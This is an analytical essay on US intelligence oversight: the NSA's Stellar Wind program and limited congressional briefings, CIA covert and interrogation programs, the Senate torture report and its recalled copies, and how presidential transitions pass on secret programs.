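Bush's first authorization lasted 30 days. He renewed it about every 45 days and had signed 43 authorizations by December 2006. Each renewal was a chance to stop the program, but the procedure favored continuing it. For each authorization, the CIA, and later other intelligence offices, wrote a memorandum on the terrorist threat. At first, the CIA analysts who drafted it did not know about the program. After they finished their draft, the CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied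 by the White House, that recommended the surveillance.

If a draft memorandum did not make a compelling case for renewing the program, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for revisions or more information about threats. The memoranda did not routinely assess whether the program was helping. The Inspectors General reported that officials who worked on later memoranda called them the "scary memos". No intelligence director refused to sign one.

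### The people without access

Bush personally decided who outside the program's operations could know about it. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization as legal on the day he learned of the program. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows, wrote the legal opinions. He did not finish his first opinion on the program itself until November 2, 2001, four weeks after it began.

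Until Yoo left in May 2003, the only other Justice Department officials outside the FBI with access were Ashcroft and James Baker, who represented the government before the surveillance court. Baker gained access only after he came across "strange, unattributed" language that led him to the program. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, never had access and learned of Yoo's role from the press. The White House turned down Ashcroft's request to give his deputy and his chief of staff access.

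Yoo argued that FISA could not constitutionally restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. But FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Yoo did not discuss this provision or *Youngstown*, a leading Supreme Court decision on how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress. Other lawyers in his office would normally have reviewed such an opinion and might well have caught both omissions.

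The NSA's own overseers could not read Yoo's opinion either. When the agency's general counsel asked for it, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The NSA's inspector general gained access to the program only in August 2002. He later asked for the opinion too, and Addington refused again. The inspector general found it "strange" that the agency had to run a legally questionable program without knowing the legal theory behind it. But he and the agency's lawyers said this had not impaired their oversight.

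Even the managers who approved targets could not read the president's authorization. An internal investigation found that this was a main cause of two early violations of the authorization.

Before 2006, only one sitting judge of the surveillance court knew about the program at any given time. Officials briefed the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, in January 2002, and Ashcroft stressed that they were not asking for the court's approval. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly succeeded Lamberth that May. Hayden briefed her the same month with Lamberth present, but she could read Yoo's letter on the program's legal basis only at the White House and could not keep a copy.

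By June 2002 more than 500 people had access to Stellar Wind. Giving access to Ashcroft's deputy and a few more lawyers would have added very little to the risk of a leak.

### What Congress heard

On October 2, 2001, Hayden told the House Intelligence Committee that the NSA had stepped up collection under its existing powers. Nine days later Nancy Pelosi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked him in a letter whether the agency had "specific presidential authorization" for its operations, the Associated Press (2006) reported. Bush had signed an authorization the week before. On October 25, Hayden and White House officials briefed Pelosi and the three other leaders of the intelligence committees: Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby.

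Hayden and his successor gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff by January 2007, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). Only 17 took place before December 2005, when the New York Times revealed part of the program. By May 2006, 31 members had attended at least one briefing, according to a declassified list described in *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (USA Today, 2006).

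Emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008) uses the list of briefings to show that most of the early ones went only to the leaders of the intelligence committees. Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, two senior senators on the defense appropriations subcommittee, also heard about the program in December 2001, presumably because the program needed money. The blog and the inspectors general together name 15 members who knew before the newspaper story.

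The administration did brief some newcomers. It briefed Pete Hoekstra when he became chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in September 2004, and Harry Reid in February 2005, soon after he became the Senate's Democratic leader. It briefed each man alone, so neither could hear other members' questions.

Limiting the briefings in this way was probably illegal. The Gang of Eight procedure was for covert action, but Stellar Wind was an intelligence-gathering program, and the president had to keep the full intelligence committees informed of such programs. Alfred Cumming, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, therefore concluded that the restriction appeared inconsistent with the law, though he noted a possible exception for protecting intelligence sources and methods (*Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*, 2006).

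Hoekstra accused the research service of bias, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, another Republican, Senator Mike DeWine, also read the Gang of Eight rule as covering only covert action. Even under that rule, the four party leaders would have been entitled to a briefing, and the administration usually left them out.

Bush defended the briefings by pointing out that congressional leaders had received more than a dozen and could express approval or disapproval. Hayden recalled that he stayed as long as members had questions, and that none ever told him to stop the program. Officials also had a practical argument for acting outside FISA. The NSA usually waited four to six weeks to start collecting under a court order, and terrorists could change their telephone numbers in that time.

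The delay was a good reason to amend FISA, and within days of the attacks the House Intelligence Committee had asked the NSA for help doing so. The agency's inspector general could not determine why that effort stopped, but anecdotal evidence suggested that officials feared a public debate would expose intelligence methods. That fear does not justify withholding information about the program from the intelligence committees, which hear about secret methods in closed sessions.

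### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and its senior Democrat, in January 2003. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the surveillance on July 17, 2003. Emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007) counts the July briefing as his second, after one in January. If his staff were right, he was vice chairman for six months before he learned of the program.

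Later on July 17, Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand because he could not show the letter even to a typist, according to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*. He wrote that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". Because security restrictions kept him from consulting staff or lawyers, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities". The briefing also reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project that Congress shut down that year. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The reporter James Risen, quoted by EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

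Because Rockefeller had to stay silent about his briefing, he could not ask the committee's lawyers, who could have told him whether FISA allowed the program. He also could not tell the committee's other members or threaten a public speech as Albert Engel had in 1945.

After Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he had heard no objection from him in nearly three years. Roberts told The Washington Times (2005) and other newspapers that a senator has significant tools to influence the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* that he had made his concerns known from the first day.

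Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have raised the matter with him or the other members who knew about the program. But Rockefeller would still have had no lawyer or technical expert to help him make his case.

Cheney later dismissed the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to protect himself. "Nobody objected," he said of the briefings in an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*. Whatever Rockefeller said at the briefing, he refused in the letter, written that same day, to endorse the program. The letter does not contradict Hayden, because Rockefeller did not ask the NSA to stop.

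### New lawyers and the crisis of March 2004

After Yoo left, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to advise Ashcroft on the program. In October 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over Bybee's old job as head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Philbin persuaded Addington to give Goldsmith access to the program, which Bybee had never had. The two lawyers found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, so Ashcroft had been certifying the program under a false impression of it.

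Philbin and Goldsmith looked for a better legal basis. They argued that when Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, it also authorized surveillance of them. This argument could justify most of the program, but not the bulk collection of Internet metadata. They advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they worked. In January 2004 the White House also gave James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, access to the program, and he shared their concerns.

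Ashcroft agreed with them on March 4, but fell seriously ill that day and went to the hospital. Comey became acting attorney general, with the current authorization due to expire on March 11. At a White House meeting on March 9, Cheney warned him that refusing to certify the program would risk thousands of lives, but Comey still refused.

The next afternoon, Cheney and other officials told the whole Gang of Eight about the impasse. It was the first time all eight had been briefed on the program together, and the White House did not invite anyone from the Justice Department. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales recorded a consensus that the program should continue, but in 2007 Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader in 2004, denied that there had been one.

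Pelosi insisted that she had objected, but her spokesman, in a newspaper report that Emptywheel quotes, did not dispute that a majority had favored continuing. The most likely reading is that most of the eight supported the program and at least Pelosi did not. The inspectors general did not interview the members, so the dispute remains unresolved. The members' views mattered because Hayden later cited their support as one of his reasons for keeping the program running on March 11.

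On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and White House chief of staff Andrew Card went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin arrived first. By Comey's account, Ashcroft, who was in intensive care after surgery, repeated the legal concerns and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the program the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general.

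Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. On March 12 Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately. Comey thought Bush had not been fully informed of the Justice Department's concerns, even though Philbin and Goldsmith had been raising them with Gonzales and Addington since December. On March 17 Bush decided to drop the activities the department could not support. Two days later he withdrew the authority to collect Internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped by March 26.

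The new lawyers succeeded where the briefed members of Congress had not. They could read the earlier opinions, compare them with what the NSA was doing and discuss the results with one another. They had not written the opinions, so they had less reason to defend them. The White House also wanted the Justice Department's signature. No law required it, but Gonzales thought it reassured the NSA and the companies supplying data. The threat of resignations made it risky to go ahead without the department.

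This check depended partly on luck. If Addington had refused to give Goldsmith access, Philbin would have had to challenge the White House without the head of the office that issues legal opinions. The check also changed less than one might expect, because in July 2004 Judge Kollar-Kotelly's court allowed the NSA to resume collecting Internet metadata in bulk, though it limited which data links the agency could use and how many people could see the results.

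### The full committees and the inspectors general

The White House finally briefed all members of both intelligence committees on May 17, 2006, the day before the Senate hearing on Hayden's nomination to lead the CIA. After his first briefing, Senator Evan Bayh, an Indiana Democrat, said that "you never know what you don't know". Roberts had insisted on briefing the full committees, arguing that his members could not question Hayden properly without knowing about the program. The Senate had leverage because the White House wanted Hayden confirmed.

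In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. They interviewed about 200 people and reported in July 2009, six months after Bush left office. Ashcroft, Yoo, Addington, Card and former CIA director George Tenet declined to be interviewed or did not respond, so the inspectors general could not determine how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers.

The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on Yoo alone. He found that the White House's strict control of access to the program had undermined the department's ability to do its job. He also concluded that officials should have begun moving it under FISA earlier, once it had become a permanent tool rather than an emergency measure.

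Hayden told the reviewers that the program was an extremely valuable early warning system, and had argued that it would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers. The Inspectors General, however, reported that most officials had difficulty naming specific successes. Most of the leads the FBI received had no connection to terrorism, though agents still thought they were worth checking, and the program generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Outsiders cannot fully judge the program's value because several cases in which it may have helped are still classified.

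The CIA's inspector general found that the agency had no procedure for assessing whether the program's reports were useful, and that secrecy had made them less useful. The agency gave access to many senior managers but to too few of the analysts who could have worked with the reports. Analysts with access often found the information vague, and some complained that they had too little training and legal guidance.

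### What the Obama administration inherited

Bush's last authorization expired on February 1, 2007, so Barack Obama did not have to decide whether to renew it. By then, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the surveillance court had approved replacements for all four kinds of collection.

| Kind of collection | First court order | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata | July 2004 | The NSA ended bulk collection in 2011 |
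| Telephone metadata | May 2006 | The NSA ended bulk collection in November 2015 |
| Content, foreign targets | January 2007 | Congress replaced the order with new laws in 2007 and 2008 |
| Content, domestic targets | January 2007 | One target remained in January 2009 |

A telephone company prompted the change for telephone records because, after the newspaper story, it no longer wanted to hand them over at the president's request and preferred a court order compelling it to do so. The order for foreign targets was harder to use. The paperwork overwhelmed analysts, and the number of foreign telephone numbers and addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The 2008 law allowed the government to target foreigners abroad without an individual order for each one. In some respects, it gave the government more power than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged.

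These changes made the program easier for newcomers to oversee. The judges now knew about the telephone program and decided about every 90 days whether to renew its order, and the intelligence committees received briefings. But the court depended on the NSA to describe its own work accurately.

On January 15, 2009, five days before Obama's inauguration, the Justice Department told the court about a serious error. The NSA had been checking incoming telephone records against an "alert list". It had assured the court that it had grounds to suspect that every number on the list was linked to terrorism, but it had not established such grounds for most of them. The new administration had to fix the problem.

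The public learned of the telephone program's scale in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order for one company's call records. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, and the NSA stopped collecting telephone records in bulk that November, fourteen years after Bush first authorized the collection. From then on the companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to obtain those connected to a particular search term.

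## CIA programs inherited in 2009 and the fate of the Senate's report

The Obama administration inherited two disputed CIA programs in January 2009 and ended both. One detained terrorism suspects and interrogated them harshly. President Bush had acknowledged this program in 2006, and Obama banned its methods in his first week. The other was a plan to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders at close range. Leon Panetta, who became CIA director in February, did not learn of it until June 23.

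### What Panetta learned in June

The CIA started the second program soon after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Officials quoted in CBS News' *Secret CIA Al Qaeda Plan Leaked In Report* said it was meant to avoid the civilian deaths that air strikes caused. The agency never decided whom to send, where to base them or how to get them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House committee investigating secret CIA counter-terrorism plan*, and it shelved the idea several times. In AP's *Sources*, former officials said that director George Tenet ended the program in 2004 and that his successor, Porter Goss, revived it.

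Panetta canceled the program the day he heard of it and called emergency briefings for both intelligence committees the next day. In a newspaper article that August, *Time for Congress, CIA to move on*, he wrote that the program had not "taken a single terrorist off the street" in seven years, and that the CIA had not shared information about it appropriately with Congress.

Panetta also opened an internal inquiry into why he had not heard about the program sooner. One possible reason is that the program was dormant when he arrived. The Daily Beast's *CIA wanted to turn assassins loose* summarized a Washington Post report that the program was about to enter a "somewhat more-operational phase" when he stopped it. If that is right, he may have learned of it only because his staff wanted to do more with it.

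Panetta's predecessors knew about the program, and a former intelligence official told CBS News that every director since 2001 had agreed not to inform Congress. Congress therefore could not object in 2004 when Goss restarted the program after Tenet had ended it, and it could not ask Panetta about the program when he took office.

### Cheney's instruction and the duty to tell Congress

Panetta told the committees that, according to notes on the program's early months, Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA not to give Congress the specifics. The New York Times reported this in July, and CBS News summarized the story in *Cheney Linked to Concealing CIA Project*. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the chairwoman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, confirmed that Panetta had said it. Former Bush officials told the Los Angeles Times that Cheney had only encouraged the agency to wait to tell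 Congress until the program was clearly going ahead.

The public evidence does not show which version is right. In either case, the CIA was still keeping the program from Congress five months after Cheney left office, even though the new president had not told it to.

Silvestre Reyes, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said Panetta's briefing had led him to conclude that the committee "has been misled" and, in at least one case, "was affirmatively lied to", the Las Vegas Sun reported. Seven Democrats on the committee had already written to Panetta saying the CIA had misled members for eight years, according to the New York Times article *Democrats Say C.I.A. Deceived Congress*.

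Pete Hoekstra, the committee's senior Republican, replied that the CIA had "never executed" the program. He called the House investigation a partisan plan to protect Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who had accused the CIA of misleading her about waterboarding in 2002. But Hoekstra also thought Congress would not have approved of the program, which is a good reason why Congress should have been told about it.

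The Bush administration had given two legal reasons for not notifying Congress, according to the ABA Journal's *Legal Strategy Backed a Secret CIA Program to Kill Al-Qaida Leaders*: Congress had already granted the CIA broad authority after September 11, and the agency never carried the program out. Dennis Blair, Obama's director of national intelligence, supported ending the program but called notification "a judgment call".

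The argument that the program never became operational is weak. The National Security Act requires agencies to tell the intelligence committees about "significant anticipated" activities, so the duty can begin before an operation does. Robert Litt, Blair's general counsel, argued at a hearing in October 2009 that "anticipated" implied some commitment to go ahead, and that agencies did not have to report every idea they explored. But he agreed with Representative Adam Schiff that significant spending would trigger the duty even before a final decision (hearing transcript in House Intelligence Committee, *Congressional Notification*, 2009).

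Litt also described a 2006 memorandum whose criteria for a significant activity included potential loss of life and approval by the president or vice president. A plan to send teams abroad to kill people meets the first criterion, and Cheney's involvement suggests that it came close to meeting the second. Litt said that both Blair and Panetta might have briefed Congress earlier if the choice had been theirs.

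The House Intelligence Committee finished its investigation in November 2010, after interviewing more than 35 people. It had examined 16 instances, under three administrations, in which intelligence officials failed to give Congress complete, timely and accurate information, according to its *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010). The report is classified, and Reyes did not reveal what it concluded about Cheney. He now said only that "certain individuals did not adhere to the high standards" of their agencies, a much milder charge than lying.

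Government Executive's *Panel faults agencies on notification of secret activities* (2010) noted that Democrats led the inquiry and Republicans objected to it. Republican Representative Jeff Miller called the investigation vague and ill-conceived, but he was also "stunned" by how easily CIA officers had hidden the facts about a program in Peru that led to the deaths of two Americans on a missionary plane.

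Blair tightened the procedures in March 2009 by telling agencies to notify the committees of significant activities within 14 days, and in October he urged each agency to make one person responsible for notification. These changes helped Congress, but Litt described no similar rule for telling a new CIA director what the agency was already doing.

### Who knew about the interrogations

On September 17, 2001, Bush authorized the CIA to detain terrorism suspects. The fullest public account of what followed is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In its foreword, Feinstein wrote that the authorization did not contemplate coercive interrogation. The CIA nevertheless used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of its 119 known detainees. Interrogators waterboarded some of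 them, slammed some against walls and kept some awake for up to 180 hours.

The CIA first briefed the leaders of the Senate committee on these techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them, according to the findings reproduced in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*. The chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information. The agency did not respond, and its officials noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January 2003.

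Jay Rockefeller, the vice chairman from 2003, also tried to investigate. In 2006 the CIA refused the full committee's request for documents.

The agency would not discuss the interrogations with the committee's other members, but it briefed some senators who were not on the committee. In October and November 2005, while Congress was negotiating a bill on the treatment of detainees, the CIA briefed several Republicans, including the majority leader, Bill Frist, and two senior appropriators, Ted Stevens and Thad Cochran. It did so at the direction of Cheney's office, to influence the talks. Goss spoke to the full committee about detention in March 2006 but gave it no list of the techniques. The CIA did not open the program to all members until September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged it publicly. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody.

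Senior executive branch officials also learned of the program late. According to CIA records, no agency officer briefed Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, when interrogators had already used them on 38 of the 39 detainees subjected to them. On White House orders, the CIA gave the secretaries of state and defense no specifics until September 2003. According to an internal CIA email that July, the White House feared that Secretary of State Colin Powell "would blow his stack". The CIA's inspector general learned of the program only after a detainee died, by which time the agency had held at least 22 people.

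### The destroyed tapes

The CIA had videotaped its interrogations of two detainees, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. In the fall of 2005, Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on detention. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, wrote on October 31 that such a commission would uncover the tapes, and he proposed asking again for permission to destroy them. A colleague agreed and warned that commissions "tend to make very broad document production demands". According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Senate rejected Levin's amendment on November 8 and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day.

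The destruction led the Senate committee to open an investigation in December 2007. In 2008 its staff read thousands of CIA cables describing the interrogations of the two men, and their findings led the committee to begin a much larger study of the program in 2009.

Brennan (2014), in *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study on the Former Detention*, dated the CIA's last use of the interrogation techniques to December 2007, before Obama took office. In February 2008 Congress passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, but Bush vetoed it. Obama imposed the same limit by executive order in January 2009 and barred the CIA from holding detainees except briefly. Feinstein warned that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen". Congress wrote the limit into law in 2015.

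### The 2010 rules on limited notice

In 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis, Congress created an exception that let presidents restrict notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight. When the White House defended this custom, Secrecy News (2009) pointed out that it was fairly recent. House Democrats wanted to make presidents brief the full intelligence committees more often, and the administration threatened a veto. Obama signed a compromise in October 2010 as part of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010.

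The act kept Gang of Eight notice but requires that all committee members receive a general description of the finding. The president must explain in writing why notice is restricted, and must give a new explanation to withhold the finding from the full committees for more than 180 days. The act also entitles the committees to know the legal basis for a covert action.

Under these rules, the senators who first heard about the interrogation program in 2006 could have received a general description in 2002. By about March 2003, Bush would have had to give them access or explain again why not. Even then, they might not have learned the truth, because the rules assign no one to check briefings for accuracy. The 180-day deadline would also have come too late for Graham, who had left the committee by then.

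The act also addressed the excuse that a program was not yet operational. When an agency starts something new under an old finding, the president must consider whether it is significant enough to report. The factors include the risk of loss of life, the money involved and whether the work needs wider authority, including for research and development. This rule would probably have covered the program Panetta canceled, since the Wall Street Journal's sources described it as an attempt to carry out a finding from 2001. However, the president only has to consider these factors and still decides whether to report. The rules also cover only reporting to Congress, so they would not have brought the program to Panetta's attention any sooner.

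### The Senate study and its critics

The Senate committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to study the whole program, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*. The CIA insisted that the staff work in a building it leased, where they read more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. They did not interview CIA officials because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation, and the agency would not compel employees to appear while they were at legal risk. The staff relied on interviews that the CIA's inspector general and its oral history program had already recorded.

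The committee approved the study in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later. Higgins, the CIA official who dealt with the committee, told a court that the full report was 6,963 pages long. The Federation of American Scientists noted that one of its three volumes has 1,858 pages on the intelligence the program produced and the CIA's claims about it.

The committee concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and its own inspector general. The agency had defended the techniques by crediting them with stopping specific plots and helping to catch specific terrorists. The staff checked 20 of the most prominent examples and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the success had no connection to anything the detainees said. In the others, the government already had the information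 from another source, or the detainee had provided it before interrogators used the techniques.

Officials who took over oversight of the program inherited these errors. The inspector general's review of May 2004 raised serious concerns, but it also repeated inaccurate information from the CIA, which the agency never corrected. A new official who read the review carefully would have been misled about how well the techniques worked.

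A long appendix to the study, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Torture report* (2014), compares the testimony of Michael Hayden, CIA director from 2006 to 2009, with the agency's records. Hayden told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every member of the committee was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program". Several senators had already written to him with their concerns.

The CIA's response, sent in June 2013, denied that the agency had actively impeded congressional oversight. But Stephen Preston, its former general counsel, conceded that the agency "fell well short" of keeping Congress informed, according to Techdirt's *The Senate Is Sitting On A Devastating Report About How The CIA*. John Brennan, the CIA director, admitted that the agency had never done a thorough, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked. He called it "unknowable" whether other methods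 could have produced the same intelligence.

In his cover memorandum to the response, which the CIA (2014) later declassified, Brennan promised that the program would not restart while he was director, but he could not bind his successors.

Republicans on the committee dissented, quoting a remark Brennan had made before his confirmation that the study was "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief" (MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). Republican staff had taken part at first, but Democrats wrote the report. The dissenters also disputed that the CIA had kept the committee uninformed until September 2002, writing that the agency had provided information in hearings, briefings and notifications from early on (quoted in emptywheel, *Shorter GOP Intelligence*).

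That reply does not address the main charge, which was about the techniques. The Justice Department did not approve them until August 1, 2002, so earlier briefings could hardly have described them as approved methods. The lack of interviews is a better objection, because the CIA's records are strong evidence of what officials told Congress but weaker evidence of why. Some of the inaccuracies may have been honest mistakes, though the messages about Graham's departure are harder to explain that way.

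Relations between the committee and the CIA broke down over the study. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, told the Senate that the agency had searched computers the committee was using. The conflict concerned an internal CIA document called the Panetta review, which Feinstein said acknowledged some of the points the agency was then disputing.

### Where the copies went

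The committee sent the full, classified report to the White House, the CIA, the Justice, Defense and State departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Feinstein hoped it would prevent a return to coercive interrogation and help officials manage other covert programs. She also hoped it would eventually become public, and she wanted agencies to hold copies because the Freedom of Information Act applies to them but not to Congress, according to Reuters' *Trump administration moves to keep full CIA 'torture' report secret* (2017).

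Republicans won the Senate in November 2014, and Richard Burr, who considered the report shoddy and unfair to the CIA, became the committee's chairman. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for the full text, but the courts ruled that it was a congressional document and therefore exempt from disclosure. On December 9, 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency, Obama's White House counsel wrote to Feinstein that Obama's presidential archive would preserve a copy.

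In June 2017 news broke that agencies were returning their copies of the Senate's report at Burr's request. The CIA, its inspector general and the office of the director of national intelligence had already done so. Accounts differ on whether the FBI had. MPR News' *Democrats upset as agencies return copies of torture report* (2017) listed the FBI with the State, Justice and Defense departments as still having a copy, while a news story reposted in Really Duck Soup's *Administration returns copies of report* (2017) counted it among the agencies that had returned theirs.

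Burr said he was protecting sensitive sources and methods. This was a weak reason to take the report away from the CIA, since the agency had supplied the secrets in it and still held the original records. Feinstein answered that "no senator, chairman or not, has the authority to erase history". Mark Warner, her successor as the committee's senior Democrat, said in his office's *Vice Chairman Warner on Intelligence Agencies Returning Copies of Torture Report* (2017) that he was very disappointed in the two agencies for giving up their copies.

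The agencies lost the only full account of the program that outsiders had assembled from the CIA's files, though they could still read the public summary and the CIA still had the files. A new CIA lawyer who wanted to check an old claim about the techniques would have to search millions of pages or ask the Senate committee for help. Human Rights First's *Sweeping torture history under the rug round two* (2017) pointed out that some Trump appointees had promised at their confirmation hearings to read the report. They too would now need the committee's cooperation.

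The returns made less difference to public access, because the courts had already ruled against disclosure, but the returns did make one remaining route harder. Unredacted's *Now is the time for archivist of the US to call the* (2017) urged the head of the National Archives to declare the report a federal record, which was easier to justify while federal agencies still had it. Even documents that are subject to the Freedom of Information Act can take years to obtain. In April 2025, the CIA (2025) answered an August 2013 request for its response to the study, more than a decade after it had published a version of that response.

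The copy in Obama's archive protects the report from disappearing, because the Senate committee cannot recall that copy simply by asking an agency to return it. But the copy is still classified, and the law on presidential records limits who can see it, so it does little for a new CIA director who needs to know what the agency did.

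## Presidential handovers since 2000 and the dispute over records

Leon Panetta learned of the CIA's dormant plan to kill al-Qaeda leaders five months into the Obama administration, even though many specialists call Obama's transition the best-run in modern times. Transition laws gave Obama's team money, offices, early clearances and briefings, but mostly left outgoing officials to decide which compartmented programs to mention.

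### What the law requires

Under the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, provides a president-elect with offices, money and services. Congress has amended the act several times so that the work starts before the election, and major-party candidates can now get help once they are nominated. Each agency puts a senior career official in charge of its part of the handover and must finish its briefing materials by November 1. These materials usually cover the agency's structure, budget, main programs and pending decisions.

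The candidates' teams negotiate agreements with the outgoing government. The agreement with the General Services Administration, due by September 1, covers offices and funding. The agreement with the White House, due by October 1, sets the terms for transition staff's access to agency employees, buildings and documents. A 2004 law lets major-party candidates submit names for security clearances before the election, so investigators can finish most of the background checks by the day after it.

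Neither a clearance nor these agreements give anyone access to a compartment. The 2004 law does contain one provision on compartmented information, which Congress took from a 9/11 Commission recommendation. It requires outgoing officials to give the president-elect a "detailed classified, compartmented summary" as soon as possible after the election. The summary must cover specific operational threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force.

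The summary has to cover major operations, but not every secret program. It should have covered the sabotage of Natanz in 2008, and it would have covered the Cuban invasion plan if the law had existed in 1960. But an aircraft in development, like the A-12, is not an operation. Neither is an AI system that sorts intelligence reports, although a summary might mention the system if a major operation depended on it. Outgoing officials decide what counts as major, and the law does not assign anyone to check the summary or pass it on to the next secretary of defense.

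After the inauguration, the new president can order any executive branch official to answer questions about any program, but by then many of the appointees who knew which questions to ask have left.

### Four handovers

The time available for these handovers has varied by more than a month.

| Election | Formal access began | Days left before the inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | December 14 | 37 |
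| 2008 | November 5 | 76 |
| 2020 | November 23 | 58 |
| 2024 | November 26 | 55 |

In 2000 the dispute over Florida's votes delayed formal transition help to George W. Bush until the Supreme Court ended the recount. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the delay cut the normal transition in half and made it harder to choose, clear and confirm new officials. Deputy department heads were not in place until the spring of 2001, and important officials below them were not in place until the summer. The commission did not claim that a longer transition would have prevented the attacks.

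Bush heard about the secret work against al-Qaeda before he took office. Bill Clinton told the 9/11 Commission that he had warned Bush in December that Osama bin Laden would be his biggest threat. Bush remembered Clinton mentioning terrorism, but not much about al-Qaeda. Bush also recalled CIA director George Tenet telling him before the inauguration that the agency had all the authority it needed. But the commission found that Clinton's advisers thought Clinton had approved killing bin Laden, while CIA officers thought they could kill him only during an attempt to capture him. Bush could not have learned of that disagreement from Tenet's assurance.

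Bush's own staff prepared much earlier for the 2008 handover. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, had National Security Council (NSC) staff write 40 memoranda on the countries and problems Obama would face. A week before the inauguration, outgoing and incoming officials jointly rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack. Cooperation and eleven weeks of preparation helped Bush's officials pass on what they considered urgent, including the cyberattacks on Iran, but the handover still left out the CIA's dormant program.

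In 2020 President Trump disputed his defeat, and the head of the GSA did not release transition help to Joe Biden until November 23, almost three weeks after the election. On December 18 news outlets reported that Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense, had halted the Pentagon's briefings for Biden's team. Miller said the two sides had agreed to pause for the holidays, but Yohannes Abraham, the transition's executive director, denied this.

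Ten days later Biden complained of "roadblocks" at the Pentagon and the White House budget office, and said his team was not getting all the information it needed on national security. Miller replied that the department had arranged 164 interviews with more than 400 officials and handed over more than 5,000 pages. Both men may have been right, since 5,000 pages can leave out the operations a new president most needs to know about. In 2022 Congress addressed the late start, but not the argument over briefings, by requiring the GSA to help each remaining candidate if more than one has not conceded five days after an election.

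In 2024, Trump's team missed the deadlines for its transition agreements with the White House and the General Services Administration (GSA). It signed the White House agreement on November 26, three weeks after the election, and an agreement with the Justice Department on background checks a week later. It never signed the GSA agreement, which would have capped private donations at $5,000 each. Susie Wiles, the incoming chief of staff, said the team would save taxpayers money by using private funding and would keep its independence. The Biden White House disagreed with the decision to forgo the GSA agreement but let the agencies begin their briefings.

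Trump had been president before, so he already knew some of the secrets, as Harold Wilson did in 1974. He would not have known about programs that began after January 2021.

Career staff on the National Security Council can fill some of these gaps. *Brief for Former Senior National Security Officials as Amici Curiae* (Foster, Zelinsky and Armstrong, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Biden's national security adviser inherited most of the council's staff from Trump's first administration. According to the same report, Trump's incoming team was asking the council's civil servants about their loyalty in January 2025. Days after the inauguration, the new administration sent about 160 of them home while it reviewed their positions.

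### The watchdogs after January 2025

Trump dismissed the inspectors general on January 24, 2025, in brief emails that cited changing priorities. Eight of them sued, including the Pentagon's. The government argued that the Constitution lets the president remove such officials at will. On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes ruled against the government because Trump had skipped the required notice to Congress. She declined to reinstate the officials because he could then give the notice and dismiss them again.

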